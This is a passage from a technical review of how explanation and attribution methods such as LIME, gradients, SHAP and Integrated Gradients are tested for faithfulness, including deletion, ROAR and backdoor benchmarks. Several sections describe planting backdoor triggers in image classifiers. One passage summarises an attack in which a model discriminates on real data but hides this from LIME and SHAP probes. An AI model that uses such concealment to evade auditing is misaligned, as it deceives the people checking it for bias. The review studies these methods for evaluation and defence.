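Noise explains much of the rest. Rao and colleagues blurred Integrated Gradients maps of 448 by 448 pixel grids with a Gaussian filter 257 pixels wide. On VGG19, the blurred maps localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explained the whole network. Blurring cancels positive and negative scores where they are mixed, so only areas with a consistent sign stand out. It also helped gradient times input on VGG19, but not on ResNets or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation. At least for some networks, pixel-level gradients contain good information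 about location, but it becomes visible only after averaging over a larger area.

### The attacked-region experiment

Göpfert and colleagues made test images in which the correct region was known because only that region had been altered. They took 112 photographs of their own, which Inception v3 could not have seen in training, and used an algorithm to divide each one into regions of similar colour. For each of up to ten of the largest regions in a photograph, they ran an iterated gradient attack that changed only the pixels in that region to push the network towards the label "wolf spider". In one example, changes to a single blossom made the network classify a photograph of flowers as a wolf spider, although the blossom still looked like a blossom to a person.

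They discarded attacks that failed or stopped making progress, leaving 608 adversarial examples. Since there were at most 1,120 attempts, more than half succeeded. Attacking several regions of the same photograph is a useful control because a method that always highlights the most prominent object cannot match every region.

Göpfert and colleagues then explained each altered photograph with raw gradients, guided backpropagation and LIME. LIME ranked its superpixels by how strongly they supported the network's prediction, and they selected the top $n$, for every $n$ from 1 to 20. For the other two methods, they discarded the negative derivatives, added the rest over the three colours and selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as LIME's $n$ superpixels contained. This gave 20 comparisons for each of the 608 images, or 12,160 explanations per method.

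Two measures compare the selected pixels $P$ with the attacked region $C$ in an image of $N$ pixels:

$$J(P, C) = \frac{|P \cap C|}{|P \cup C|}, \qquad H(P, C) = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Ham}(P, C)}{N}$$

The first measure is the Jaccard index. The second uses the Hamming distance $\operatorname{Ham}(P, C)$, which counts the pixels that belong to one set but not the other. Suppose the attack covered 4,000 of the 89,401 pixels in a 299 by 299 image.

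| Selected pixels | Correct pixels | Jaccard index | Hamming likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000, mostly correct | 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4,000 at random | about 179 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the two sets share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the Jaccard index is 0.60. They differ in 2,000 pixels, so the Hamming likeness is $1 - 2{,}000/89{,}401 \approx 0.98$. The Hamming likeness is high for all three because every unattacked pixel that a method leaves out counts as a match. It is even higher for an empty selection than for a random one. The Jaccard index is much easier to interpret.

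If all the methods select the same number of pixels, both measures depend only on how many of those pixels are correct, so they must rank the methods identically. The published ranks differ slightly, which suggests that the selections were not always the same size. For example, a gradient map might have had too few positive values to select the required number of pixels.

For each comparison, Göpfert and colleagues ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) and averaged the ranks.

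| Method | Mean rank, Jaccard | Mean rank, Hamming |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Raw gradient | 2.58 | 2.59 |

If there were no ties, LIME's mean rank of 1.36 means it came first in between 64% and 82% of the comparisons. The ranks do not show how large its advantage was. The number of comparisons also overstates the evidence, because the 20 selections for each image are nested and all the images come from 112 photographs. Still, LIME's lead in mean rank is large, and all three methods did clearly better than random selection.

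None of the methods can be expected to match the region exactly. As Göpfert and colleagues note, the attack only changed the prediction from one label to another, and pixels outside the region can still contribute to the new label.

### Why LIME may have done better

Göpfert and colleagues chose the region in advance. The attack followed derivatives, but it changed pixels in that region whether their derivatives were large or small, so there is no strong reason to expect the largest derivatives to be there.

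A linear model makes this clear. Its gradient is the same for every input, so all ten attacks on one photograph would leave the raw-gradient map unchanged, and the map could not reveal any of the regions. LIME would notice the attack, because its coefficients depend on the pixel values as well as the weights. Suppose a superpixel has 1,490 pixels in three colours, the mean absolute weight is 0.01, and the attack moves every value by 8 levels out of 255. The superpixel's coefficient rises by about

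$$\frac{1{,}490 \times 3 \times 0.01 \times 8}{255} \approx 1.4$$

Real networks are not linear, which is presumably why raw gradients still beat random selection. But the experiment essentially tests which part of the image has to return to normal for the decision to change back, and LIME is better suited than raw gradients to such questions about removal. Gradient times input would also detect the change in the linear model, so LIME's advantage here does not depend on querying the network instead of differentiating it.

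LIME also benefits from the shape of the attacked regions, because both LIME and the attacks use whole patches of similar colour. Göpfert and colleagues point out that LIME's default segmentation differs from theirs, which makes a perfect score almost impossible, but both algorithms follow colour boundaries, so their patches probably overlap a lot. The outlines of LIME's patches come from the photograph, not the network. *Playing the network backward* found that the edges in LIME's maps stayed highly similar (correlation 0.86) after the researchers replaced VGG-16's learned weights with random ones. Attacking arbitrarily shaped regions that cut across colour boundaries would show how much the similarity in shape helps LIME.

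Pooling may matter even more than shape. Suppose the derivatives in the attacked region are on average twice as large as elsewhere, but vary randomly from pixel to pixel with a Gaussian distribution. There are 21 times as many pixels outside the region as inside it, so many outside pixels have large derivatives by chance. Of the 4,000 pixels with the largest magnitudes, only about 1,150 lie in the region, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.17. Averaging the same magnitudes over patches of 1,490 pixels removes almost all the random variation, leaving the attacked patches with averages twice as large as the others. If the patches matched the region's borders, the Jaccard index would be close to 1.

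The information is the same in both cases, and only the unit of scoring differs. Göpfert and colleagues matched the number of selected pixels but did not pool the gradients over LIME's superpixels. Pooling would have made the comparison fairer. Blurring had a large effect in Rao and colleagues' grid tests, which suggests that pooling could have changed the ranking.

Göpfert and colleagues probably put raw gradients at a further disadvantage by discarding negative derivatives. They did this to match LIME, for which they used only superpixels that supported the prediction. But an attacker would darken pixels with negative derivatives, and these may have contributed to the wrong label as much as the pixels the attacker brightened. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found that gradient methods located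 planted patterns better on all three of their datasets when they ranked pixels by magnitude instead of signed value.

Saturation could have contributed too. An attack that continues after the label has changed may push the wolf-spider score onto a plateau, where the derivatives in the attacked region are small even though undoing the attack would lower the score. LIME would not have this problem, since hiding the region removes the attack. To explain the result, the plateau would have to shrink the derivatives for the attacked pixels more than for the others. High confidence alone would not do this, because as the probability approaches 1, the softmax shrinks the derivatives for all pixels by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Göpfert and colleagues do not report the network's confidence after the attacks, so it is hard to say how likely it is that saturation contributed.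 Stopping each attack as soon as the label changed would test this explanation.

Guided backpropagation's second place needs a different explanation because its maps contain little information about the class. They are less noisy than raw gradients and tend to reproduce the image, so they may also reproduce the fine pattern that the attack added. The successful attacks may also have been concentrated in large or detailed regions that guided backpropagation would have highlighted anyway. Comparing these maps with those for the original photographs would show how much of the overlap was due to the attack.

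The experiment is good evidence that LIME, as people usually run it, finds attacked patches better than unpooled raw gradients do, but it is weak evidence for Göpfert and colleagues' explanation based on semantics.

### Planting a trigger during training

Adversarial attacks exploit sensitivities a network already has, but researchers can also train a new one into it, called a *backdoor*. They add a small pattern, the *trigger*, to some of the training images and give those images the same wrong label. The network learns to assign that label whenever the trigger appears and otherwise works more or less normally. When an image contains the trigger, a faithful map should highlight it.

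Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted backdoors in 36 networks based on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of the networks learned one trigger, a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The other half learned eight triggers that varied in colour, shape or texture and had different target labels. The triggers appeared either in the bottom-right corner or in random positions. For each network, the researchers applied seven explanation methods to up to 100 test images, then used an edge detector to draw a box around the highlighted area in each map.

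They measured the overlap between this box and the trigger with the Jaccard index. They also restored the original pixels inside the box and counted how often the correct label came back, which they call the *recovering rate*. This second measure has the advantage of filling the box with real image content, whereas most removal tests use grey patches. The table shows their results averaged over the 36 networks. *Feature ablation* hides the cells of a fixed grid one at a time.

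| Method | Overlap with the trigger | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Raw gradient | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.64 |

LIME ranks first on one measure and second to last on the other. Guided backpropagation does better than raw gradients on overlap, as it did in the attacked-region experiment, but worse on recovery.

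The recovering rate does not penalise oversized boxes. A box around the entire image would restore the original photograph and give the highest rate the network's accuracy allows. LIME's boxes seem large in some cases. For triggers of different shapes in the corner, its average overlap on ResNet-50 was 0.17, but the correct label came back every time. If the box always contained the whole trigger, it was about six times the trigger's size, as one would expect from a method that cannot highlight less than a superpixel. LIME's results also varied widely around its average of 0.39. Lin and colleagues report that it often matched the trigger exactly but failed badly in some extreme cases.

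Overlap has the opposite weakness, because it penalises maps that correctly show that the network uses only part of the trigger. If a network responds only to one 20 by 20 corner of a 60 by 60 square, a perfectly faithful map would have an overlap of $400/3{,}600 \approx 0.11$. In VGG-16, raw gradients highlighted only the edges of large triggers. Restoring the highlighted area often failed to bring back the correct label, so the maps had missed part of the trigger that mattered, rather than correctly showing that the network relied only on edges.

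These results also show how much a method's overlap can depend on whether its scoring units line up with the correct region. For 60-pixel squares in the corner, occlusion's overlap averaged 0.54 over the three types of network. For squares in random positions, it fell to 0.15. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed steps of the sliding window, which happen to suit the corner. LIME's overlap hardly changed, from 0.44 to 0.42. Its superpixels can follow the edges of a plain square anywhere in the image, so LIME again benefits from a target with clear colour boundaries.

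Yang and colleagues object that Lin and colleagues cannot guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. Their own benchmark uses a half-transparent watermark as the trigger, to keep the altered images closer to ordinary ones. They also use invisible triggers that differ from image to image. They test a map by replacing the $k$% of pixels it ranks highest with pixels from the clean image, rather than by drawing a box, and checking whether the network still predicts the target class.

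Their measure of localisation is *trigger recall*, the share of the trigger's pixels that fall among those $k$%. If the selection is as large as the trigger, a recall of $r$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $r/(2 - r)$. Finding 3,000 of 4,000 trigger pixels then gives a recall of 0.75 and, as before, a Jaccard index of 0.60.

A map could highlight enough pixels to disable the backdoor without covering the whole trigger. Yang and colleagues are particularly concerned that explanation methods built on adversarial attacks might select the pixels that most easily suppress the target class. They therefore also measure how far the true class's score recovers. All nine methods they tested were better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the true class's score.

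For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues used versions of ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. Methods that score individual pixels generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method. Gradient methods such as SmoothGrad did best on the small photographs, while Integrated Gradients and its variants did best on the traffic signs and were more consistent overall. Combining Grad-CAM with pixel-level gradients improved its results on all three datasets. More visible triggers were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the network needs little adjustment to learn an obvious pattern.

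The benchmark is less useful for comparing gradients with surrogates because Yang and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which they regard as unreliable and slow. Like Lin and colleagues, they found that Grad-CAM is a poor choice for locating small triggers, but their results cannot confirm or contradict LIME's high recovering rate.

### Shortcuts and synthetic scenes

Tests that plant a known cause still need a control. If Clark and colleagues had tested only the network that relied on the watermark, all five of their methods would have looked accurate, even though the methods also highlighted the watermark in the other networks. The same could happen with backdoors, since a bright square stands out in almost any photograph. One can check this by applying the same method to the same image in a network that has no backdoor. If the map still highlights the square, then highlighting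 it in the backdoored network is weak evidence that the method detected the backdoor.

A method's rank can also depend on how well its units fit the planted feature, as Telnoff and colleagues showed for LIME using identification codes. Standard LIME would therefore look worse on a benchmark with small, thin features than on one with large patches of uniform colour, even if the network relied equally on both kinds of feature.

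Computer-generated scenes give researchers more control over what is in the image. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark from 2022, pairs generated scenes of simple objects with questions about them, so researchers know exactly where the relevant objects are. Yang and colleagues point out that the objects cast shadows, which lie outside the regions that count as correct. A network might use a shadow to recognise a shape, and a faithful map would then score lower for highlighting it.

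## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the network

Researchers know which pixels produced a decision only in benchmarks where the cause was planted. Faithfulness tests therefore treat the explanation map as a prediction of how the network will respond to changes in the input, and researchers can check that prediction.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes parts of the photograph in the map's order, highest score first, and records the class probability after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two series of images as

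$$x_{\text{del}}^{(k)} = (1 - M_k)\odot x + M_k \odot x_0, \qquad x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)} = M_k \odot x + (1 - M_k)\odot x_0$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $x_0$ is the image that supplies the fill, and the mask $M_k$ is 1 for the $k$ highest-ranked of $N$ pixels and 0 for the rest. The result of each test is the average probability over its series, which is roughly the area under a curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

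With a good map, the probability falls quickly in the deletion test and rises quickly in the insertion test, so the deletion score is low and the insertion score is high.

Suppose a photograph has four patches that contribute 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 to the output, and the contributions simply add up.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.34 |
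| Reverse order | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.66 |

We compute each area by joining the points with straight lines. For the right order, this gives $0.25 \times (0.5 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0) \approx 0.34$, where the first 0.5 is half of the starting value. Random orders average 0.50. The formula above leaves out the starting point and would give 0.21 and 0.54. The difference is negligible with thousands of pixels, but it matters when a test removes a few large patches.

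Both tests use only the order of the scores, so a map that gave the patches 4, 3, 2 and 1 would also get 0.34, even though it badly understates the first patch's share.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two related measures in 2020 for explanations that pick out a set of words. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them for a selected set $R$ and a score $s$, such as the probability of the predicted class:

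$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

The input $x^{\setminus R}$ lacks the selected words, and $x^R$ contains only those words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the output, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should preserve the output. To test a full set of scores, researchers select the top-ranked words and often average the results over several cut-offs, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

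The same explanation can score well on one measure and badly on the other. In the earlier saturating network, either $a$ or $b$ is enough for an output of 1. An explanation that selects only $a$ has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible, because $a$ alone preserves the output. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible here, because $b$ keeps the output at 1 when $a$ is removed. If the network instead needed both features, selecting only $a$ would give 1 on both measures, which would be the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness.

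### Testing the sizes of the scores

Faithfulness correlation, from a 2020 paper by Bhatt, Weller and Moura, checks whether the scores track the effects of removal. A researcher draws many random sets $S$ of a fixed size, replaces the features in each set with baseline values, and correlates the drops in output with the summed scores $\phi_j$:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Big)$$

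In the four-patch example, the true contributions have a correlation of 1, while the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a correlation of 0.94. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the correlation.

*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does penalise scores of the wrong size. For random changes $I$ to the input, it is the mean squared difference between the change in output that the explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

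$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. If $I$ hides one of the four patches at random, and hiding a patch counts as a change of 1, the true contributions have an infidelity of 0. Halving them all raises the infidelity to about 0.02 but doesn't change the correlation or the deletion curve.

When $I$ is in the input's own units, the formula needs a slope for each feature, but Integrated Gradients and LIME return contributions. For the earlier linear model $3a + 0.1b$ at $a = 0.1$, $b = 10$, the contributions are 0.3 and 1, which correctly answer the removal question. But putting them into the formula and setting $b$ to zero gives a predicted change of $1 \times 10 = 10$, when the output falls by only 1. Dividing each contribution by the feature's difference from its baseline gives the slope the formula needs.

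### Masked images are unlike real photographs

These tests share LIME's problem with unnatural masked images. The probability may fall because the map highlights the evidence the network used, or only because grey blotches disrupt the network's prediction. In Agarwal and Nguyen's freight-car example, greying out the background was enough to lose the prediction, so a map that ranked the background first would have an excellent deletion score.

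The pattern of missing pixels can also act like an adversarial example. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. They warn that optimising single pixels would exploit weaknesses specific to the network being explained, so they remove square regions during training instead.

Someone could also exploit the problem. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP feed it, so the explanations hide the discrimination. A deletion test that used similar inputs would probably confirm those explanations, because the model would not discriminate on those inputs either.

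#### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019 to separate lost information from unfamiliar images:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top $k$% of each image with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Compare its test accuracy with that of a network trained after removing a random $k$%.

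The new network was trained on many images with missing pixels, so a mismatch with its training data can no longer explain a fall in accuracy. Removing the pixels ranked highest by a good explanation should reduce accuracy much more than removing pixels at random. A companion test, KAR (Keep And Retrain), keeps only the top-ranked pixels. If the ranking is good, the new network should learn well from them.

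Hooker and colleagues found that on several large image datasets, many popular methods, including raw gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, were no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad beat it, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that uses their variance.

The network retrained for ROAR may rely on different features from the original, as with Shah and colleagues' DiffROAR. If two features $a$ and $b$ are always equal and the original network uses only $a$, a faithful map ranks $a$ first. But a network retrained without $a$ can learn to use $b$ with no loss of accuracy, which makes the faithful map look worthless. This is probably common in photographs, because neighbouring pixels are highly redundant. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since testing six methods at five levels of removal requires 30 training runs, even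 without repeats.

A retrained network can also learn to identify the class from the shape of the removed area. Suppose a map of a handwritten 7 highlights exactly the strokes, and the test paints them grey. The retrained network can still recognize the 7 from the shape of the grey area, so accuracy stays high even though the map selected the right pixels.

#### Filling the gaps less visibly

In 2022, Rong and colleagues focused their criticism on this leak and proposed *ROAD* (Remove And Debias) as an alternative. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed area harder to detect. ROAD uses the original network without retraining it. They report that it needs up to 99% less computation than ROAR and that different versions of the test agree more closely about which methods are best.

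A smoothly filled image is still not a real photograph, and a large hole becomes a blur. Smooth filling also affects scattered and compact maps differently. If a map selects isolated pixels, the fill can mostly restore them from their neighbours, so removing them changes little. If it selects a whole muzzle, the fill cannot restore it. ROAD may therefore undervalue a raw-gradient map even when the network is sensitive to those scattered pixels. This is reasonable for measuring what evidence the photograph contains, but less so for measuring what the network is sensitive to.

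### The choice of test can favour a method

Han and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the type of perturbation. Using the life-expectancy data and a second dataset on loan repayment, they took the features each method ranked highest or lowest, either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise, and measured how much the prediction changed.

LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test set features to zero, while raw gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added Gaussian noise. This held across datasets and models, and whether the test changed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked features, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem for explanation methods.

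The linear model $3a + 0.1b$ shows why. At the same input as before, zeroing $b$ changes the output more than zeroing $a$ does, so a zeroing test favours methods that rank $b$ first. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically changes the output by 3 through $a$ and by 0.1 through $b$, so a noise test favours methods that rank $a$ first. Integrated Gradients measures contributions, as LIME does, so a zeroing test favours methods that measure contributions over methods that measure sensitivity, whether they are gradient or surrogate methods. The experiment used tabular data, but deletion tests on photographs also replace pixels with a fixed fill, so they should favour methods that measure contributions too.

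For infidelity, one can work out in advance which explanation will win. Sarpong and Commey give the scores that minimise it:

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\big[II^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(s(x) - s(x - I))\big]$$

This is the solution to a linear regression of output changes on input changes. The evaluator's choice of distribution for $I$ largely determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. If $I$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the first factor is $1/\sigma^2$, and the step used to prove SmoothGrad and C-LIME equal reduces the whole expression to the average gradient. SmoothGrad at that noise level, with enough samples, therefore has the lowest possible infidelity. If $I$ hides random features, the lowest infidelity belongs to a LIME-style regression constrained to match the network's output on the original input.

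In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that tests based on synthetic changes may favor particular explanation methods, and that an evaluation should not depend on how a model behaves away from real data. Their alternative, AXE, measures how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the model's outputs across a real dataset. They report that it detects the kind of attack that hides discrimination from LIME and SHAP.

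Because AXE avoids unnatural inputs, it can give a perfect score to an explanation that names the wrong feature. If features $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data and the model ignores $b$, $b$ still predicts the model's output as well as $a$ does. Only inputs where $a$ and $b$ differ can show which one the model uses, and AXE excludes those inputs.

The size of the removed units also matters. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) tested class activation maps by removing regions rather than pixels, because the maps are much coarser than single pixels. They add that no metric is neutral across families of methods.

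Poor controls can also make a complicated method look better than it is. Kavak and Wachinger examined versions of Integrated Gradients that replace the straight path with a curved one from an image generator. These methods usually change the baseline too, so it was unclear which change had improved their deletion and insertion scores. In tests on three datasets and two types of classifier, straightening the paths preserved or improved the results. Averaging straight-path attributions over 16 random-noise baselines outperformed both generator-based versions on deletion and insertion. One method they reviewed guided its paths with a reward trained on the test metric, but its own ablations showed that it kept 96–99% of its best score without that guidance.

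### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations differently, even for the same model and input. In their example, the model has four features that are either present or absent, and its output never falls when a feature is added. The table shows the output rescaled to equal 1 when all four features are present. Infidelity here compares each feature's score with the effect of removing only that feature.

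| Explanation | Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation does best on one test. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 0.05, so they are far from sufficient. Because they produce so little without features 3 and 4, removing those two does the most damage, so C scores best on comprehensiveness.

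Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree because features interact, so a disagreement between them is useful evidence of interaction in a deep network. If the features' contributions simply added up, removing the selected features would change the output by exactly the amount they contribute on their own, and the two measures would rank all selections of the same size identically.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight faithfulness criteria in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results. They argue that the criteria measure more than one quantity. Researchers agree that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a heatmap could mean that the output depends on the highlighted pixels, that those pixels are enough to produce the output, or that the scores predict the effects of changing the input.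 A researcher has to choose the meaning that fits the explanation's use before testing it.

One case study is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling people why they were refused credit, which uses Shapley values to choose the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the bank's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

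Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would fail in the opposite case, where either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle which ranking is better for credit notices. Under their argument, a test can still be wrong for its purpose or badly run. The paper shows that the criteria can conflict, but it has no experiment on trained networks to measure how often they do.

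### A comparison on vision transformers

The results of Schinagl and colleagues show how much the ranking of real methods can depend on the measure. They tested attribution methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with two *vision transformers*, networks that process an image as a sequence of square patches. They averaged each result over black, grey and blurred fills to reduce the influence of the fill.

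They also report the *average drop*. They multiply the photograph by the map, scaled from 0 to 1, and record the percentage by which the score falls. A smaller drop is supposed to mean that the map keeps the parts of the photograph that matter to the score. The table shows part of their results for the transformer with smaller patches.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Average drop | Seconds per image |
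|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 84.3% | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 22.9% | 0.251 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.396 | 12.5% | 0.860 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 48.7% | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 11.2% | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| AHA, refined | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 12.5% | 0.547 |

ViT-CX and TIS mask or remove patches and observe the output. MDA searches for the best order of patches for each image. AHA, Schinagl and colleagues' own method, is a network that learns to predict maps. Its refined version takes three further training steps on the image being explained.

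Among the ten entries in the full comparison, MDA ranks fourth on insertion minus deletion but ninth on average drop, while ViT-CX ranks eighth and third. One reason the rankings differ is that deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores, while the average drop uses their values. The average drop is also easy to manipulate. A map that gives every pixel the maximum score explains nothing, but it gets a perfect 0% because it leaves the photograph unchanged.

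AHA and MDA both optimise deletion and insertion directly. This is legitimate if the user wants good scores on those metrics, but it makes the methods' strong results poor evidence of faithfulness in any wider sense. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two metrics are proxies that depend on the fill, and report that ROAD and another metric also favour AHA. AHA's maps follow object boundaries closely, but AHA builds them with its own large vision network. Some of that sharpness may therefore come from what this second network has learned about objects, not from the classifier.

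TIS, the strongest method in the table without such training, scores patches by removing them. Integrated Gradients did clearly worse than TIS but much better than Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues designed for convolutional networks. The comparison leaves out LIME and raw gradients, so it provides little evidence about surrogate models. It suggests that removal-based methods do well on removal tests, as expected from Han and colleagues' results.

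### Interventions inside a language model

Researchers can avoid unnatural inputs by changing values inside the network instead, although the altered internal state may also be unnatural. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents the model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder uses 32,768 features to represent the values in one layer.

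They trained two *probes*, small classifiers that use these features to predict whether a film review is positive. One was linear, and the other was a neural network with one hidden layer. They attributed each probe's output to the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, using the average activation as the baseline where the method needs one. They used each probe's weights as a simple comparison.

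The researchers measured the effect of each of 116 features by increasing it at the last word and recording how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table gives rank correlations between the attribution scores, averaged over 2,000 reviews, and the measured effects. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

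| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe: Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural probe: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural probe: size of weights | −0.01 | – |

The three attribution methods are mathematically identical for the linear probe. For the neural probe, they correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more than any of them did with the measured effects. Agreement among the methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since it may come from similar assumptions about the same probe.

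The results for direction are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear to be. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the test reviews and in the background reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so this difference is mostly sampling error, and its sign is close to random. The correlation should therefore be near zero even if SHAP explained every review perfectly. The weights do not have this problem, and the test suits them because increasing a feature measures sensitivity.

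Scores for individual sentences support this reading. Xie and Al-Moubayed also switched features off in 100 sentences and compared the effects with SHAP scores for the same sentence. Among active features, the correlation for direction was 0.14 with the linear probe and 0.09 with the neural one. These correlations are weak, but better than the −0.31 and −0.44 found with averaged scores.

SHAP explains the probe, but the interventions change the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because people use such attributions to learn about the language model. However, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe would fail this test if the probe relied on features that the language model does not use to choose its next word. The experiment is therefore good evidence against reading attributions of a probe as facts about the underlying model, but weaker evidence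 that SHAP or Integrated Gradients misdescribe the function they explain.

In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit, and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, sentence-level SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit added an emotional clause, but only 0.52 when it deleted the one emotional word. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also contribute, because most features are inactive in most sentences, so a feature switched off by the deletion has an activation close to the average and gets a score near zero.

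### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose that any study using attributions should state ten things:

1. The model, its training, and the exact output being explained, such as a class score or a probability.
2. What counts as a feature, and any processing before display, such as taking magnitudes, smoothing or clipping.
3. The baseline, or the set of baselines.
4. What it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method alters the input.
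5. The path, or the way the method samples masks.
6. Which mathematical guarantees, such as completeness, the method has and lacks.
7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining error.
8. The result of at least one randomisation test.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. The known failures that could affect this case.

A short example entry for Integrated Gradients lists a ResNet-50 and its class score, a baseline blurred over 30 pixels, and a straight path with 200 steps. It also gives an integration error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps and an insertion score of 0.74.

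To compare even that insertion score with another study's, a reader would also need to know the fill, the size of the units restored at each step, how the researchers computed the area, and what a random order scores on the same images. For LIME, researchers should also report the surrogate's $R^2$, which the checklist does not name. As Shanklin and colleagues' argument implies, they should also say what the map is meant to show about the network, since sensitivity and the effect of removal require different tests.
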